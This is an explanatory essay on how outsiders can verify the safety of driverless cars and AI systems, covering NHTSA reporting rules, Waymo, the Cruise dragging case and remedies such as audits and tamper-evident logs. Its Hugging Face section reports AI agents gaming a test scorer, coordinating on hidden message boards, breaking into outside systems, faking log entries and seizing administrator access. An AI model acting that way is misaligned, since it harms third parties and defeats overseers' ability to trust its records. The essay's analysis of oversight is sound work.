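Comparing a machine with people requires data on both. Suppose that people fail in 5% of emergencies of some kind and a machine fails in 2%. A trial would need about 460 cases for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence. On the road, at one case per ten million miles, people and the machine would each have to drive 4.6 billion miles. A simulator trial would need about 460 people, since a person is hard to surprise twice with the same emergency, whereas the experiment with Boeing 747 pilots had eighteen.

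The automated system would also need to be tested in 460 different cases, because running identical software 460 times in one scene would show only how it handles that scene. Testing 460 pilots in one scene would at least show how pilots vary. The fairest design would use many scenes, with some pilots and some software runs in each.

Outsiders should write the test scenarios and keep them secret, so that neither the engineers nor the participants can prepare. The trial should include long uneventful stretches for both people and machines, so that the emergency comes as a surprise. Both should have the same time to act and the same information, unless better sensors are part of the machine's claimed advantage. The judges should decide in advance what counts as a failure and include harm from unnecessary actions. If the real choice is between a person alone and a person supervising a machine,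 the trial should compare those two arrangements.

Much less evidence would be enough for tasks that people do very badly. HEART's estimate for an unfamiliar task done at speed is a 55% chance of error. A machine that was equally unreliable would have only a 4% chance of handling four independent cases in a row. Four successes in four fair trials could therefore show that a machine was better, if the 55% were certain, but HEART's range around it is wide.

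Human reliability in specific rare events is generally as uncertain as the machine's, though often for a different reason. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so an emergency that happens once in ten million miles happens to them about 320,000 times a year. A random sample of 460 of these cases would measure a 5% failure rate to within about two percentage points, but drivers who handle such emergencies well rarely leave a record. Dashboard cameras could help if researchers chose the recordings by situation and not by outcome. Airliners so rarely lose both engines just after take-off that even perfect records would not give a precise failure rate for the crew or for a machine that might replace them.

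## Why is it hard for outsiders to check?

To test driverless cars fairly against human drivers, a regulator would have to ask the operating company for almost everything, including the cars, the software and the records of past emergencies. Without the company's help, outsiders face three obstacles.

Outsiders usually lack the data. For example, Waymo hasn't published how many closed lanes its cars have encountered, so nobody else can calculate what share of them the cars enter.

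Outsiders can't reproduce the conditions of a real emergency. A city can't cut the power to a third of its streets to see how robotaxis respond, and an AI model may detect that a staged emergency is a test. Testing a model from outside can't rule out that it will behave differently on rare inputs.

Even with good data and a realistic test, outsiders may not know whether the system they tested is the one in use. A company can change a car's software overnight, or release an AI model with different instructions, tools or filters from the version it gave testers. AISI's hacking test, for example, used models without their usual misuse filters.

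### What American crash reports leave out

The only national record of driverless-car crashes comes from an NHTSA order that requires companies to report them. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has set the rules since June 2025:

| Deadline | Driverless-car crashes that companies must report |
|---|---|
| Five days after learning of the crash | Someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle needs towing |
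| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with expected damage above $1,000, or with less damage if the driverless car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

A crash can count in NHTSA's records even if nothing touched the driverless car, as long as someone alleges that the way it drove contributed. For example, a collision between two cars swerving around a stalled robotaxi could appear in those records, but Waymo leaves such crashes out of its own comparison with human drivers. A company that doesn't report fully and truthfully faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

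However, companies don't have to report an incident unless there is a crash, even if a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus, enters a closed lane or blocks an ambulance. Since 2025 they have also been able to leave out minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the robotaxi. Those crashes could help show whether robotaxis get hit from behind because they stop unexpectedly.

The order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive. Teoh and colleagues found 159 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, but 70 of them involved companies other than Waymo. They couldn't calculate crash rates for those companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless miles.

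Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operating domain, and the written description of the crash. An outsider needs the first two to know which system crashed and whether it was somewhere the company had approved. Teoh and colleagues read reports from 2021 to 2024 and found that nearly all the descriptions had some text blacked out, and a few were blacked out entirely. NHTSA says companies have also mislabelled driver-assistance systems as full automation and vice versa, and that it is working with them to correct the data.

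David Harkey, the president of IIHS, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale. But in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), he said the data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". His researchers had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, then read the descriptions one by one. They recommend that companies report miles by month and location, and that NHTSA stop companies from blacking out entire descriptions. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) also says that inconsistent reporting leaves no common standard for judging companies' safety claims.

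NHTSA had already considered such changes and rejected them in May. It explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that the order is an early-warning system for finding defects and wasn't designed for comparing companies. The agency can ask for mileage when it investigates. It also argues that reporting near misses would add to companies' work, and that independent verification would delay reports it needs while the evidence is fresh.

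These arguments are reasonable for near misses, which are numerous and hard to define, but a fleet operator surely knows its mileage, which is a single number. California already requires operators to report their mileage to the state, as Virginia's transport department pointed out in its comments to NHTSA. NHTSA estimates that companies spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the order. If each of the 67 companies with driverless cars spent two hours a month reporting its miles, that would add 1,608 hours, or about 8%. An inspector could check a sample afterwards, so verification needn't delay the first report. NHTSA will have another chance to decide whether to require mileage when it turns the order into a permanent regulation, as it plans to do.

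### What Waymo wouldn't tell San Francisco

Politicians can also ask a company directly. On March 2, 2026, San Francisco's supervisors, the members of the city's legislature, held a hearing about the December blackout. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled, and one had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo apologised, but it declined to disclose:

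- how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic
- how many remote operators it had for the size of its fleet
- when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

The first answer would have shown how much harm the cars did. If 1,500 cars each blocked a lane for one minute, they caused a total of 25 hours of obstruction, or 750 hours if each blocked it for half an hour. The other two answers would have helped the city judge whether the same thing could happen in the next blackout. The supervisors could count stalled cars without Waymo's help, but they couldn't see how many people were answering the cars' requests.

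### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Waymo openly refused to answer. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM), gave regulators an incomplete account that looked complete.

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. According to Cruise, its car couldn't have avoided hitting her. But the car then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side collision, but it was dangerous with a person trapped underneath.

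Cruise had a 45-second video that showed the dragging. According to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024), the company said it had tried to send regulators the whole video, but that they received only part of it because of internet problems. Even if internet problems cut the video short, they can't explain why a written report left out the dragging. Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. A later 30-day report to NHTSA did mention the dragging, according to Smith (2024), a legal scholar who studies automated driving.

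The company agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold off on a criminal charge while a company meets their conditions. Humanoid Liability, a website about legal claims over robots, reports that the company also paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and further penalties to the state.

These amounts were tiny for a company that had lost nearly $6 billion since the end of 2019, according to Fortune (2023). The other consequences were much more serious. California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, and Michigan Public (2024) reports that the company paused its driverless service everywhere and that its chief executive and other senior managers resigned. The robotaxi programme eventually shut down. A company that expects such consequences has a strong reason to hide the worst unless it thinks regulators will find out anyway, in which case it has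 a strong reason to disclose everything.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents (Rogerson, 2024, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). It severely criticised Cruise's leaders and blamed them for an adversarial approach to regulators (Welch, 2024, *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*). An investigation can therefore produce findings that embarrass the company that pays for it. But Smith points out that GM was also a client of Quinn Emanuel, and that the firm's report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but doesn't cover GM's.

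### How the Hugging Face attack came to light

A car crash happens on a public street, where there may be witnesses, but AI developers run most of their tests on their own computers. Outsiders may learn nothing about a test unless it affects computers elsewhere, as happened in July 2026, when agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each one had to break into a piece of software. Some were given impossible tasks by mistake. They looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave each other messages in a shared system for downloading software. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

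Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. Their report and OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 give these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's agents are already using unauthorised message boards during training |
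| July 8 | Agents in the ExploitGym test set up the main message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| July 29 | OpenAI agrees to an outside investigation |
| August 26 | The investigators publish their report |

The public first heard about the attack from the victim, before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents. By then, the message boards had existed for about two months without causing any harm that outsiders could see. Another incident took longer to become public. An AI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June, but this was not disclosed until September.

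### What the investigators could and couldn't see

OpenAI gave the investigators far more than outsiders usually get, though with firm limits:

| Could see | Couldn't see |
|---|---|
| About 1,300 records of individual agents' actions, with their written reasoning | The main model involved, which they couldn't run because OpenAI had deactivated it |
| Over 70,000 messages and files from the main message board | OpenAI's systems directly, though they could request more data |
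| Nine OpenAI researchers, whom they questioned in some depth | Agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which was outside the agreed scope |
| OpenAI's offices, for six days in total | How the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern |

This access changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI had first reported that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Hiding the answers more carefully wouldn't remove that reason for another attack.

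The investigators also checked whether their data were complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in their records for the agents that had written them. From this they estimated that their records included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, and a little over 90% of the activity itself. A company that handed over only harmless records would probably fail such a check, unless it had removed the same events from the board too.

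The records were less trustworthy than a car's crash data, because the agents had tried to tamper with them. About 7% contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The fakes that investigators found were all small, obvious experiments, but the investigators couldn't rule out better fakes. By July 19, the day before OpenAI copied the message board's contents, agents had also gained administrator access to the system that held it.

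There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose records they were examining. Wijk and colleagues warn that the agents made mistakes that took some time to notice. The agents might also have shared blind spots with those they were reviewing.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, though the private version had over 100. The investigators could state whether the removals affected their conclusions, and they wrote that nothing important was missing, apart from exceptions noted in the report. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. They also admitted that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their wording.

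The report is good evidence of what the agents did between July 7 and July 13, but much weaker evidence of how often they would do it again, because nobody outside OpenAI could run the main model in new situations.

### What each remedy would let an outsider verify

Outsiders could check more if they had better access or legal powers, but each of the main proposals covers a different part of the problem:

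| Remedy | What an outsider could verify | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Whether the company's conclusion follows from its evidence | Evidence that the company left out |
| Independent audit | Whether records and procedures match the company's claims | Events that never entered the records |
| Embedded evaluators | How the company tests and uses its current systems | Whatever the company keeps from them or forbids them to publish |
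| Incident investigators | What happened in one failure, and why | How often similar failures occur |
| "Careful and competent" driver standard | Whether a car's conduct meets a stated benchmark | Conduct that nobody reports |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company has to state its assumptions, so critics can challenge a particular step, such as the claim that a simulator is realistic. NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles and make their safety more transparent, but withdrew it on June 26, 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

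Auditors can test the evidence behind a safety case. If they check 300 randomly chosen incident records and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1% (the "rule of three"). But this check covers only the records that exist. To find missing records, auditors need a second source, such as police reports or complaints to the company. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of AI developers from 2028.

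Embedded evaluators work inside a company for longer than an audit or a six-day visit. They are probably the best way to find out which system is in use, because they can examine models the public never sees, such as the main one in the Hugging Face attack. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. Both promises are voluntary, and their value will depend on whether the evaluators can publish unfavorable findings without permission.

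Incident investigators need legal powers for the same reason. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, opened an investigation after a Waymo struck a nine-year-old near a school, without needing Waymo's invitation. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that OpenAI should give a neutral investigator editorial independence and the same access that the NTSB gets. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have outsiders investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings.

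Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which automated cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. This standard is stricter than a comparison with the average driver. A careful and competent driver's crash rate would be hard to calculate, like the alert driver's, but an inspector can apply the standard to a single event without mileage data. For example, a careful driver who lost sight of a police officer behind passing traffic would not assume that the officer's signal to stop no longer applied.

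The United States has no equivalent yet. In July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for its first performance standards for automated vehicles, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). Office of Management and Budget records describe a planned rule on "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests. Repeatable tests are fair to companies, but passing one would be weak evidence of how a vehicle handles situations the test didn't anticipate. By November, NHTSA was proposing rules for automated cars' lights and had a workshop on wider automated-driving rules due in December, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026).

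### How do we check people?

New drivers don't have to submit a safety case. An examiner watches them drive for a short time in ordinary traffic, and the state then issues a licence that usually lasts for years. The test includes almost no emergencies, so it is much weaker evidence than Waymo's 271 million miles.

There are reasons to accept less evidence about a human driver than about an automated car. Examiners have long experience of what people who pass the driving test can do, and a new driver's eyesight and common sense are like other people's. An automated car's behavior can change overnight with a software update, and one faulty update can affect thousands of cars, whereas a bad driver can hurt only the people nearby.

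Drivers also face checks after they get their licences. Witnesses can describe what a driver did, and a court can ask the driver to explain it. A driver who causes a crash may lose their licence, go to prison or have to pay damages, which gives drivers a personal reason to be careful even when no examiner is in the car. A company responsible for an automated car can pay damages too, but it can't go to prison, and an injured person may need the company's own records to prove a claim against it.

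These checks on people are unreliable, though. About half of all American crashes are not reported to the police, according to IIHS. Witnesses forget, and drivers lie or don't know why they failed to brake. In the Cruise crash, the human driver who first hit the pedestrian fled, while the driverless car that then dragged her recorded video of the crash.

### Could machines be easier to verify?

Automated cars have cameras and other sensors, and NHTSA expects their companies to be able to report crashes in detail. An engineer can replay a crash in the same software with one detail changed, such as a pedestrian's position. Cars could also record the emergencies they handle well.

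Companies could make these logs harder to falsify by computing a short code from each day's log and sending it to a regulator that night. Changing even one character of the log would produce a different code, so the regulator could later detect any alteration without having kept a copy of the log. The same method would show whether a car was running the software version that the regulator had tested. It would help less with an AI model that people use over the internet, since they can't inspect the computer that runs it. It also wouldn't reveal an event that was never logged. In 2026, NHTSA received suggestions for tamper-evident records like these but decided that they were outside the scope of its crash-reporting order.

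A machine with complete logs that outsiders can inspect would be easier to check than a person. But if only the company can read the logs, the public may know less about the machine than it would about a person, who has to answer questions in court.

### Why developers keep things secret

Companies have some good reasons to limit what they publish. Technical details can help competitors, and Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed some material for this reason. Videos from cars show passengers and passers-by who never agreed to have the footage published. A full account of how agents broke into a system could help someone else do the same. A published test loses much of its value because developers can train on it.

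Publishing data can also put a company at a disadvantage. Because Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive, outsiders can calculate its crash rate and criticise it, while a competitor that publishes nothing avoids the comparison. Waymo gains credibility by publishing, but a company with a worse record would have less to gain. Requiring every company to report the same figures would remove this disadvantage.

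Most of these reasons justify restricting who sees the information, but not keeping it from everyone outside the company. An inspector can watch a video without publishing it, and an auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement. Some figures also need little protection. A competitor might learn something about Waymo's costs from the number of remote operators per car, but Waymo would probably reveal no trade secret by saying how long its cars had blocked the road.
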